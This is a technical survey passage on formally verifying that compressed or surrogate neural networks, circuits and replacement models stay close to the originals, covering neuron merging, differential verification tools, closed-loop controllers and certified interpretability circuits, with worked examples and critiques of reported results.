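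For example, if ReLU layers of at most 10 neurons are merged into at most 5 groups, with weights of up to 0.5, values no larger than 1 and τ = 0.01, then a = 5 and b = 0.06. The bound is 0.06 after one layer, 0.66 after two and 6.66 after three. (The misprinted formula would give a negative error.) The original network's outputs are never larger than 1, so a surrogate that always returned 0 would have an error of at most 1, which is a better guarantee than 6.66.

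Each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 10, so it reaches about 6,700 with six layers. Keeping the bound below 0.1 would require a τ of about 0.00015 for three layers and 0.00000015 for six, and few neurons are likely to match that closely.

The bound grows this fast because it assumes that, at every step, every weight is as large as the largest one, every neuron in the previous layer is off by the full amount, and all the errors push in the same direction. In a real network, many of the errors would cancel. The doubling is mostly avoidable, since the step from one layer to the next only uses the distance between each neuron and its merged counterpart. Tracking that distance alone gives a factor of a + L·p·τ per layer, which is 5.05 here, and a bound of about 1.89 after three layers. This bound is smaller but still grows exponentially with depth. Verifiers that compute which values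 two particular networks can reach usually give tighter bounds but need more computation.

Prabhakar gets M from the size of the input and the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Chau and colleagues object that this constant is hard to compute.

Prabhakar's paper reports no experiments, so Chau and colleagues wrote their own implementation. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with four layers of at least 400 neurons, the implementation could remove about 55% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Their code compares individual incoming weights rather than totals from groups, so it would put C and D at a distance of 1, although Prabhakar's definition merges them exactly. The full method might therefore remove more neurons.

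### Neurons that differ only in scale

Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, extend exact merging to neurons like ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x). They start from lumpability, a method for merging the states of a Markov chain without changing the results of an analysis, and observe that Prabhakar's condition is the same as one form of it. Their extension relies on the fact that

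ReLU(r · y) = r · ReLU(y) for every r > 0.

If one neuron's bias and incoming weights are all r times those of another, its value is always r times the other's. Deleting it and adding r times its outgoing weights to those of the other neuron leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every input. The method needs no data or retraining.

The printed condition is too weak when two neighbouring layers both contain such groups, because it adds up the raw weights and ignores the scales. Suppose A is ReLU(x) and B is ReLU(2x), and C and D again have incoming weights 1, 3 and 2, 2. Both pairs of weights add up to 4, but for positive x, C equals x + 3·2x = 7x and D equals 2x + 2·2x = 6x. Merging one layer at a time and comparing the updated weights avoids this error. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which prune only one layer of each network.

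In one experiment, an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, shrank from 205,856 parameters to 116,144 with no increase in error. But Ressi and colleagues had first made a layer redundant by overwriting 112 of its 128 neurons with combinations of the other 16. The result shows that the method can remove existing redundancy, but it is little evidence of how much redundancy ordinary training leaves.

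The zero-error result also required all the weights in the layer to be positive. With mixed signs, accuracy fell quickly, because applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. Removing neurons that are combinations of several others is therefore exact only if those others always have inputs of the same sign.

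### Surrogates that err on one side

An upper limit proved for the surrogate's output also holds for the original's if the surrogate simulates the original or if its output is never lower than the original's.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges any neurons in the same layer, however different, and gives the merged network intervals as weights. Suppose two neurons feed two others with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, and each pair is merged. The four weights span the interval 7 to 11, and the method multiplies this interval by the number of merged source neurons, which gives 14 to 22. Without this multiplication the method would be wrong. For example, if an input of 1 passes through two neurons and all the weights are 1, the output is 2, but merging the two neurons and keeping the weights at 1 would give 1.

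The proof replaces the values of the merged source neurons with their average. If n neurons have nonnegative values v₁ to vₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, their total contribution Σ wᵢvᵢ equals their average value times some number between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest. That number is in the interval, so the interval network simulates the original.

Merging neurons widens the range of possible outputs. Merging the two hidden neurons of the running example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives one neuron with an incoming weight anywhere from −1 to 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For x between −1 and 1, the merged network's output can be anything from 0 to 2, while f stays between 0 and 1. So we can use the merged network to prove that f never exceeds 2 on this interval, but not that it never exceeds 1.

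Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested this on a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. An optimisation program did not finish on the original network but could compute output ranges for the merged versions. They chose the groups at random, 30 times for each number of groups. The upper limit on the output fell as the number of groups rose, but with only two groups it varied by a factor of 2 depending on which neurons were merged. The exact output range was unknown, so the experiment does not show how far even the best limit was from the true one.

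Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build a merged network with ordinary weights whose output is never below the original's. First they split each hidden neuron into two copies, one with the positive outgoing weights and the other with the negative ones. Then they split the copies again, so that increasing a copy's value can only raise the output or can only lower it. This makes the network up to four times larger but does not change its output.

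Neurons of the same type can now be merged safely. When two neurons have positive outgoing weights and increasing either neuron's value raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights. This cannot lower the network's output, provided that the values from the previous layer are not negative. So if the merged network's output never exceeds a limit c, neither does the original's. Merging all neurons of the same type leaves at most four in each hidden layer.

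If the merged network exceeds c for some input but the original does not, the method splits some merged neurons and tries again, as in counterexample-guided refinement. On ACAS Xu properties, adding this method to the verifier Marabou made verification significantly faster in most cases, and a small merged network was usually enough to decide whether a property held.

The guarantee doesn't limit how far the merged network's output can rise above the original's, so it gives no value for δ. Chau and colleagues also point out that the method needs a network with a single output. For a classifier, one has to build the property into the network before merging, so the merged network can't be used to study anything else.

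Relying on such a result also means trusting the programs that produced it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines abstraction with proof production, in which a verifier writes out a proof that a separate program can check. For a merged network, a complete proof must show both that the merged network has the property and that the property carries over to the original.

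### Grouping neurons by what they do on sample inputs

Neurons with very different incoming weights may still produce similar outputs on the inputs that matter. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) therefore runs a set of training images through the network, records each neuron's values, and clusters neurons with similar records. It keeps the neuron closest to the centre of each cluster and adds the outgoing weights of the others to its own.

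With the drop in MNIST accuracy limited to 1 percentage point, merging removed 5.7% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 50 neurons, 13.3% with layers of 100, and 61.7% with layers of 1,000. When accuracy was allowed to fall to about 95%, the last three layers shrank to around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. Wide networks evidently contain much more redundancy for this task.

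These figures do not measure agreement with the original, though. If the original is right on 95% of images and the surrogate on 94%, the two can still disagree on up to 11%, since they may make their mistakes on different images.

Ashok and colleagues prove an error bound that adds up, layer by layer, the error that the weights carry forward and the distance between each deleted neuron and the one that replaced it. They measure that distance only on the recorded inputs, so the bound holds only for those inputs.

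This matters for their main application, proving that small changes to an image do not change its label. They run a verifier on the merged network, then widen the resulting ranges by the measured distances to get ranges for the original network. The proof has to cover every image in a small region, but the distances come from single images, and two neurons that agree at one point can differ at nearby points. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2 − x) are both 1 at x = 1. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the original network gives 2x − 2 for x between 0 and 2, but the merged network gives 0 throughout. So the proof holds for the original network only if the neurons stay as close across the whole region as they were on the sample.

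Even with these measured distances, the transfer broke down after modest merging. The original network had six layers of 300 neurons, and the verifier proved it robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the method transferred proofs for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, the number fell to 63, and with 19.4% it fell to zero. At that last setting, the verifier could still prove the merged network itself robust on 196 images, but the ranges had become too wide to prove anything about the original.

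Chau and colleagues go further with LiNNA, a tool that replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of several remaining neurons. It finds the best weights by least squares on the recorded values, then adjusts the outgoing connections. In the wide MNIST networks where their version of bisimulation removed 55% of the neurons, LiNNA removed 80% without a significant loss of accuracy. On a smaller network for recognising clothes, accuracy with LiNNA held steady until about 60% of the neurons were removed, while with bisimulation it was already falling rapidly at 40%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, accuracy did not hold steady over any such range.

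Their error bound also grows geometrically with depth. It uses a norm of the weight matrices rather than the number of neurons times the largest weight, and it does not need the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They describe it as better than Prabhakar's, but it holds only for a given set of inputs on which every replacement error stays below a known limit, whereas Prabhakar's follows from the weights and can cover any bounded domain.

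The real errors were much smaller than the bound. On images that LiNNA had not used, Chau and colleagues divided the error of each replaced neuron by the largest error on the training images. The geometric mean of this ratio was very small when they removed 30% of the neurons, and it stayed below 0.3 in all cases but one even when they removed 90%. For some neurons and images, however, the ratio was above 1, so the largest error on the training images is not a safe limit for new inputs.

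They also tried to repair the surrogates. For each network, they collected 1,000 images that the original and a half-sized surrogate labelled differently, and restored deleted neurons until the labels agreed. When they chose each neuron by testing all the candidates, the median image needed only one or two. This corrects the known disagreements but does not rule out others.

### Whether a merged network is easier to understand

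Prabhakar suggests that a smaller network with a guaranteed error bound could help with explanation, and Chau and colleagues state that smaller networks are easier to understand, but neither paper tests this with people.

Exact merging reduces the work of explaining a network without adding any risk of a wrong conclusion. If two neurons always have the same value, an explanation of one also explains the other, and the surrogate keeps a record of which neurons were merged. The same is true of neurons that differ only in scale.

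The benefit is less clear for the methods that remove the most neurons. A network with six layers of 1,000 neurons still has about 2,300 after DeepAbstract removes 61.7% of them, which is far too many to read one by one. In LiNNA, each remaining neuron can replace parts of many deleted ones, so its outgoing weights combine several roles and may be harder to interpret. An interval such as 14 to 22 is enough for a proof about the output range, but it does not show what the original neurons compute.

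Merging also does not address the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sparse replacement networks address it by using more units.

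## Verifying that two given networks stay close

A distilled student or pruned copy of a network usually comes without an error bound. Someone with both networks can still use a verifier to bound how far apart their outputs can get. A verifier is a program that proves that a statement holds for every input in a domain or finds a counterexample.

### The difference network

Most verifiers accept a single network, so the first step is to turn two networks into one. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, do it as follows:

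1. Stack the first layers of f and g, so that both receive the same input x.
2. Run the remaining layers side by side, with zero weights between the two halves. If g has fewer layers than f, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
3. Add a final layer that subtracts g's outputs from f's.

The merged network computes f(x) − g(x) exactly. The worst-case error δ is the largest magnitude of its output on the domain, so any method for bounding a network's outputs can also bound δ. To test a particular δ, the verifier checks whether the output can leave the interval from −δ to δ. It may return a proof that the output stays inside, return an input for which it leaves, or run out of time. Running both networks on such an input confirms the violation.

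Xiang and Shao call the result the approximate bisimulation error. Their relation pairs only final outputs, so a small error shows behavioural faithfulness but does not show whether the intermediate steps match. The construction also works when g is a circuit extracted from f, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

### Bounding the difference by hand

In the running example, the two small networks f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 both equal |x| for x between −1 and 1, so the correct answer for a verifier is δ = 0.

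Interval propagation replaces every value in the merged network with a lower and an upper bound. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU(1 − x) lies between 0 and 2, so f lies in [0, 2], h in [−1, 3] and f − h in [−3, 3]. This last range is far too wide because intervals do not record that all the neurons share one input, so they allow f to reach 2, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

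The usual remedy is branching, which splits the domain and bounds each piece separately. On a piece of width w, the interval bounds on f − h are ±2w if x is positive and ±w if it is negative. Proving δ = 0.01 therefore takes 200 pieces on the positive side and 100 on the negative side. No finite number of pieces can prove δ = 0, and the number needed for a given δ > 0 grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

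Zonotopes do better by keeping track of the input. Each value becomes a linear expression in x plus some error terms, and each error term can be anything between −1 and 1. Linear layers transform these expressions exactly. A ReLU is also exact if its input cannot change sign on the piece. If it can, the ReLU adds a new error term. For x between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4. Carrying this through both networks gives

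f = 1/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/4 and h = 1/2 + e₃/2,

so f − h lies in [−1, 1]. After a single split at 0, no ReLU input changes sign on either piece. Both networks reduce to x on the right and −x on the left, and the difference is exactly 0. Two pieces are enough to prove that the networks are equal. If the domain ran up to 2 instead, the same procedure would find inputs above 1 where the two differ.

A verifier can also branch on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. Each split removes an error term, and for a ReLU network the search eventually ends, but n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

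### Three relations and their cost

The strictest relation between two networks f and g is exact equality, f(x) = g(x) for every x in the domain. Closeness within δ allows their outputs to differ by at most δ. For classifiers, top-class equivalence requires f and g to give their highest score to the same class on every input. A small δ does not guarantee top-class equivalence, because when two classes are almost tied, a small difference in scores can change which class ranks first.

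All three are hard to check in the worst case. For ReLU networks on a domain bounded by linear inequalities, earlier work showed that checking closeness within δ is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for top-class equivalence. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known algorithm for ruling out counterexamples can take exponential time.

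Choosing a very simple surrogate g does not make the comparison easy, because the verifier still has to analyze all of f. Suppose g always returns 0. Checking that f and g are within δ of each other then means checking that f's output never leaves [−δ, δ], which is already a hard problem. Checking exact equality can be just as hard. If r(x) is the amount by which f exceeds some limit, then f respects the limit everywhere exactly when ReLU(r(x)) equals g.

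### Carrying safety proofs over to ACAS Xu

Xiang and Shao tried the method on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with surrogates that had only two hidden layers of 10 neurons. For each pair, they computed an upper bound on the surrogate's error, widened the unsafe region by that amount, and checked whether the surrogate stayed out of the widened region, which would mean the original was safe too.

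This worked for 18 of the 27 networks. The other nine results were inconclusive, and checking the original networks showed that six were safe and three were not. Whether a safe network passed depended on its error bound, which was at most 0.0254 for every one that passed and at least 0.0369 for the six that didn't.

The method saves only about 19% of the verification time overall, though the paper describes the saving as significant. Checking all 27 original networks took about 2,238 seconds. Checking the surrogates took 13 seconds, but nine cases were inconclusive, and checking those on the original networks took another 1,792 seconds. The networks that were slowest to verify mostly had loose error bounds. The listed times also appear to leave out the calculation of the error bounds, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the whole original. The method makes more sense if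 one bound can be used for many safety properties on the same domain.

### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

Bounding the two halves of the merged network separately discards useful information when f and g are nearly the same. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a small network with an exact copy of itself. The true difference is 0, but ordinary zonotopes only bound it to [−1, 1] because each copy gets its own error terms, which don't cancel.

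Differential verification avoids this by bounding the difference at every layer. Let x and y be the values of one layer in f and in g. Before the activation function, the next layer's difference is

(W_f x + b_f) − (W_g y + b_g) = W_f (x − y) + (W_f − W_g) y + (b_f − b_g).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference introduced by this layer. The added difference is small if the two networks' weights and biases are almost equal. A ReLU cannot increase the difference, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y. When a network is compared with its own copy, every term is zero, so the bound is exactly 0.

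Suppose f contains the neuron ReLU(x), g contains ReLU(1.01x), and x lies between −1 and 1. Bounding each neuron's output separately places their difference between −1.01 and 1. Tracking the difference itself through the computation places it between −0.01 and 0.01, a range about 100 times narrower.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced the approach in 2020 with two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, which bound each difference above and below by linear functions of the input. Teuber and colleagues rebuilt it on zonotopes in VeryDiff. VeryDiff distinguishes nine cases at each pair of ReLUs, since each neuron may be always positive, always negative or undecided. Six need no further approximation, and the other three add an error term.

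Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pairs in which the second network was a pruned copy of the first, in some cases with further training. On ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved closeness for 150 queries, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved it for 121. VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster on the queries both tools solved. On MNIST networks, it proved closeness for 352 queries and α,β-CROWN for 175. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff also beat NeuroDiff, by 169 to 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 to 410 on MNIST. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 against 62, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its techniques for attacking networks. Someone who suspects that a surrogate is unfaithful may therefore do better with a general verifier.

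The gain depends on the two networks having similar weights. For f and h from the running example, interval arithmetic on the differences gives −1 to 1, which is no better than the ordinary zonotopes above. The two networks are equal on the domain, but their second neurons compute different things, so the layer-by-layer differences are large and cancel only at the end. A student trained from scratch is likely to have the same problem. The method suits surrogates made by a small change to the original. For instance, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced with polynomials, with the rest of the network unchanged.

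### Agreement where the original is confident

Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences slows proofs of top-class equivalence. Near f's decision boundary the two best classes are almost tied, so with any nonzero bound on the difference, g's top class could be the other one. Top-class equivalence is usually false on a large domain anyway, since pruning nearly always moves the boundary a little.

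They propose to require agreement only where f's confidence is at least some threshold p. Confidence here is the softmax probability, which a classifier computes from its raw scores z as

softmax_i(z) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j).

If class i has probability at least p, every other class has probability at most 1 − p. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

z_i − z_j ≥ ln( p / (1 − p) ) for every other class j.

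With p = 0.9 the lead is at least 2.20, and with p = 0.99 it is at least 4.60. If the raw scores of f and g never differ by more than 1.09, then by the 2δ rule for leads, g must choose the same class as f wherever f is at least 90% confident. A bound on the difference is useful again because inputs near the boundary are excluded.

The tests used small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The domains were boxes measured in standard deviations of the inputs, rather than tiny regions around single data points. VeryDiff proved 77 queries, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only ten of the networks. On three of those it matched VeryDiff's threshold, but that threshold was p = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which is so high that the guarantee covers hardly any inputs.

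When the original network f is the reference, the theorem guarantees that the surrogate g agrees with f wherever f is confident, but someone who has run only g does not know where that is. With g as the reference, the guarantee applies wherever g is confident, so running g is enough to tell when its answer can stand in for f's. In either case, the condition is harder to prove if the reference network is wrongly confident everywhere, and if it is never confident, the condition holds trivially and guarantees nothing.

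### Closeness inside a control loop

A controller's output changes the state of the system it controls, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. If f and g start from the same state and give slightly different commands, they receive different inputs from the second step onwards, so a bound on their difference for equal inputs no longer applies.

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore compare the networks on different inputs as well. They require

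‖f(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ + δ for all x and y in the domain.

When x = y, this is ordinary closeness within δ. The extra term allows the outputs to differ by up to a further L for each unit of distance between the inputs.

Suppose the system follows the linear rule x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, where u_k is the controller's command. Let d_k be the distance between the two systems after k steps. Then

d_{k+1} ≤ ‖A‖ d_k + ‖B‖ (L d_k + δ) = q d_k + ‖B‖ δ, with q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ L.

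Both systems start from the same state, so d_0 = 0, and adding up the steps gives

d_k ≤ ‖B‖ δ (q^k − 1) / (q − 1) when q is not 1.

If q is below 1, the distance never exceeds ‖B‖δ/(1 − q), however long the systems run, but if q is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The earlier room temperature example likewise had a fixed bound only because the gap shrank at every step.

Habeeb and colleagues' example of a rocket landing, with L = 1, δ = 2 and ‖B‖ = 0.1, shows the difference. In one version of the dynamics, q is 1.101, and the bound is 3.2 after 10 steps and about 30,000 after 100. The rocket starts only 60 units above the ground, so a bound of 30,000 is useless. In a version with more damping, q is 0.901, and the bound is 1.3 after 10 steps and never exceeds about 2. The distances in their simulations were consistently smaller than the bounds.

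To check the condition, they build a merged network that takes x and y as separate inputs and returns the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs. It computes each distance with pairs of neurons, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), as in the |x| network. A verifier then looks for a pair of inputs that violates the inequality. For collision-avoidance networks with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, every check took less than a second. On larger networks that control rockets, the verifier typically found violations within seconds, while proofs took longer, especially as the networks grew.

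With such a bound, a safety proof for one controller can carry over to the other. If the two systems stay within a distance ζ of each other, and every state the first can reach is more than ζ from the unsafe states, then the second is also safe for as many steps as the bound covers.

### Comparing a tree or a rule list with a network

A verifier can check a decision tree against a network f without first converting the tree into a network. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by the tests on the path to it, and returns one value c. For each leaf, the verifier checks whether f stays between c − δ and c + δ on that box. If every leaf passes, the tree is within δ of the network on the whole domain.

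The tree with 100 leaves approximates |x| in steps of width 0.02. On the leaf from 0.20 to 0.22, it returns 0.21. Interval propagation bounds f between 0.20 and 0.22 on this leaf, which proves an error of at most 0.01 without further splitting. The same calculation works on the other 99 leaves because the tree has already divided the domain into small pieces.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, LinearizeNN, in which the surrogate has a linear formula for each input region. The original network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates the images, and the two together form one network with 203,000 parameters and only four inputs. For each region, the verifier must show that the combined network's output stays within a fixed margin of the linear formula.

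Rule lists need slightly more preparation because each rule applies only to inputs that match no earlier rule, so its region may not be a box. One can cut the region into boxes, but a long list with overlapping rules can produce a great many of them.

The main limit on δ comes from the jumps between the tree's leaves. Because a ReLU network f is continuous, if neighbouring leaves return c₁ and c₂, then f must differ from one of those values by at least |c₁ − c₂|/2 at their border. So δ can't be less than half the largest jump. For example, a tree that returns 0 or 1 has a worst-case error of at least 0.5 against any network that returns a probability.

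For such a tree, comparing its class with f's on each leaf works better. The check will fail on leaves that f's decision boundary passes through, but it can pass on the others. The leaves that pass form a known part of the domain where the tree is guaranteed to agree with f, so the analyst can rely on its answer there.

High-dimensional inputs are a bigger obstacle. A leaf ten tests deep restricts at most ten inputs. If the inputs are the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, at least 774 of them can take any value, and most images in the box look like noise. The network is unlikely to give the same answer on all of them, and its answers on noise matter little in practice. Restricting the domain to realistic images would help, but no simple formula describes that set. Leaf-by-leaf checks are therefore most promising for networks with a handful of inputs, such as controllers.

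### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the leading verifiers on common hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, held in Lisbon. The benchmarks of the 2025 round give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Networks (2025) | Parameters | Inputs |
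|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input domain matters at least as much. The VGGNet16 tasks start with changes to a single pixel. The transformer tasks allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per task. Neither set of tasks comes close to covering all the images a network might receive. Only the ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input space, and those networks are tiny.

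Comparing two networks is harder than these tasks because the merged network contains both of them. The bound δ also has to hold across the whole domain the analyst wants to draw conclusions about, which is usually much larger than the neighbourhood of one image.

Transformers are the most relevant case for language models and among the hardest to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads. They are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they replace layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. Language models have billions of parameters, so proving that a whole one stays close to its surrogate is far beyond what these tools can do.

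Verifiers also make mistakes. Under the strict scoring rules in 2025, three of the seven tools gave answers that Kaulen and colleagues counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Most of these came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not produce proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had none. The organisers also found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, five tools had faulty answers. Claims of exact equality, or of a very small δ, are the most vulnerable to rounding, since a proof about ideal arithmetic may not hold for the numbers a computer produces.

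## Verified bounds for circuits and sparse replacement networks

Verifiers cannot yet compare a whole language model with a surrogate, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually make narrower claims, such as those about the circuit behind one behaviour or the replacement network for one layer. Some of these claims are narrow enough to verify. Interpreting a network can also make the proof easier, because someone who knows how the network works has fewer cases to check.

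### Circuits that match the network across a region

To run a circuit, the researcher must choose values for the components outside it, which is called patching. Zero patching sets them to zero, and mean patching sets them to their averages over a dataset. Most methods for finding circuits test the result only on sample inputs, so the circuit may still make large errors on inputs between the samples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan define two guarantees that cover every point of a continuous region.

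An input-robust circuit stays close to the network f when the input changes. Write f_C(z | α) for the output of circuit C on input z when the components outside C have the fixed values α. The requirement is

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where Z is made up of small neighbourhoods around a batch of reference inputs.

A patching-robust circuit stays close when the patched values change. For each reference input x,

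‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the other components can produce on some input in Z.

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), let the circuit be the first neuron, with the second patched to zero. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the second neuron is already zero, so the circuit meets both requirements with δ = 0. If the region runs from −0.1 to 1, the circuit gives 0 at x = −0.1, where f gives 0.1. The second neuron can also take any value from 0 to 0.1 in this region, and patching in 0.1 at x = 0.5 raises the circuit's output from 0.5 to 0.6. Both requirements therefore need a δ of at least 0.1. Ten random test inputs from this region would all be positive about 39% of the time, and the test would then find no error.

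To verify input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues build a difference network from f and a copy of the circuit, with one shared input. For patching-robustness, they instead run the circuit on x and f on some z in Z, and give the components outside the circuit their values from f. The verifier then has to bound the error for every z.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the whole network and tried removing each component in turn, keeping each removal if the smaller circuit still passed a check. They ran this search with two different checks, one using sampled inputs and the other using the verifier α,β-CROWN. They used small image networks, with single neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others, and found one circuit for each of 100 batches of inputs. The sizes and times below are averages.

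| Dataset | Size with sampling | Size with verifier | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time with sampling | Time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

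All the verified circuits held across the region by construction, because the search rejects any removal it cannot verify. The sampled circuits often failed despite passing their own test, which is the more informative result. Making the circuits reliable took only 2% to 26% more components, so the main drawback was computing time.

The results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found with zero or mean patching, between 33% and 63% stayed within the bound for all values the other components could take. The verified circuits were about the same size, and on MNIST they were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero patching. On CIFAR-10 the verified search took an hour and a half.

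These guarantees are local because each proof covers only small changes to the images in one batch, and another batch may need a different circuit. Explaining how a network recognises stop signs in general would still require showing that one circuit works for all the batches.

### How small a faithful circuit can be

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

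v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six nodes with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if combining its nodes with ⊕ gives x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
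| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails if any single node is removed, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves a working circuit. The circuit v₂, v₄ needs both nodes, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.

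The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both faithful on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary node. But v₁ reads x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ recover it by cancelling x₁. Proving that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore does not identify a unique mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes the same limit of certified circuits and recommends benchmarks whose true circuits are known by construction.

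Stronger kinds of minimality generally require more checks, and each check can be slow. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks, while repeated passes find a locally minimal one in at most about n² checks. A single pass of n checks finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

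To see why, suppose the pass ends with a circuit C, but some smaller part of C is also faithful. Let i be a component of C outside that part. When the search tested removing i, the circuit without i still contained the smaller part, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The search would therefore have removed i, which contradicts i being in C.

Faithfulness is not monotone in the six-node example, since adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of component values from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on a single input there. The last condition is demanding and fails even for the two hidden neurons in the running example, because either can have the value 1, but never both at once.

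When faithfulness is monotone, blocking sets can also give a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks every faithful circuit. Each faithful circuit must therefore contain at least one member of every blocking set, so it must be at least as large as the smallest collection that does this. Using blocking sets of up to three components, Hadad and colleagues found that some circuits from the single-pass search matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful.

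### Stable circuits that may still disagree with the network

A circuit discovery algorithm takes a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and returns a circuit. Swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can change that circuit considerably. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove that the circuit their method selects does not depend on a few examples.

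They delete each example with probability 0.6, run the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component goes into the certified circuit if they can be confident that it appears in more than 95% of such runs. Components that are neither reliably present nor reliably absent stay out. With 99.9% confidence, the same procedure would make the same decisions about the certified components after up to r changes to the example set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example. The radius r is

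log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down,

where t is the voting threshold and p the deletion probability. With t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is about 1.17, so r is 1. Larger example sets tolerate more deletion, and in some experiments r reached 59.

Because the method only reruns the discovery algorithm, it works with large networks such as ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small, at about 2.4 times the algorithm's usual running time. For the same reason, it proves nothing about whether the circuit agrees with the original network. An algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every example set would still get a certificate, because the votes would be unanimous.

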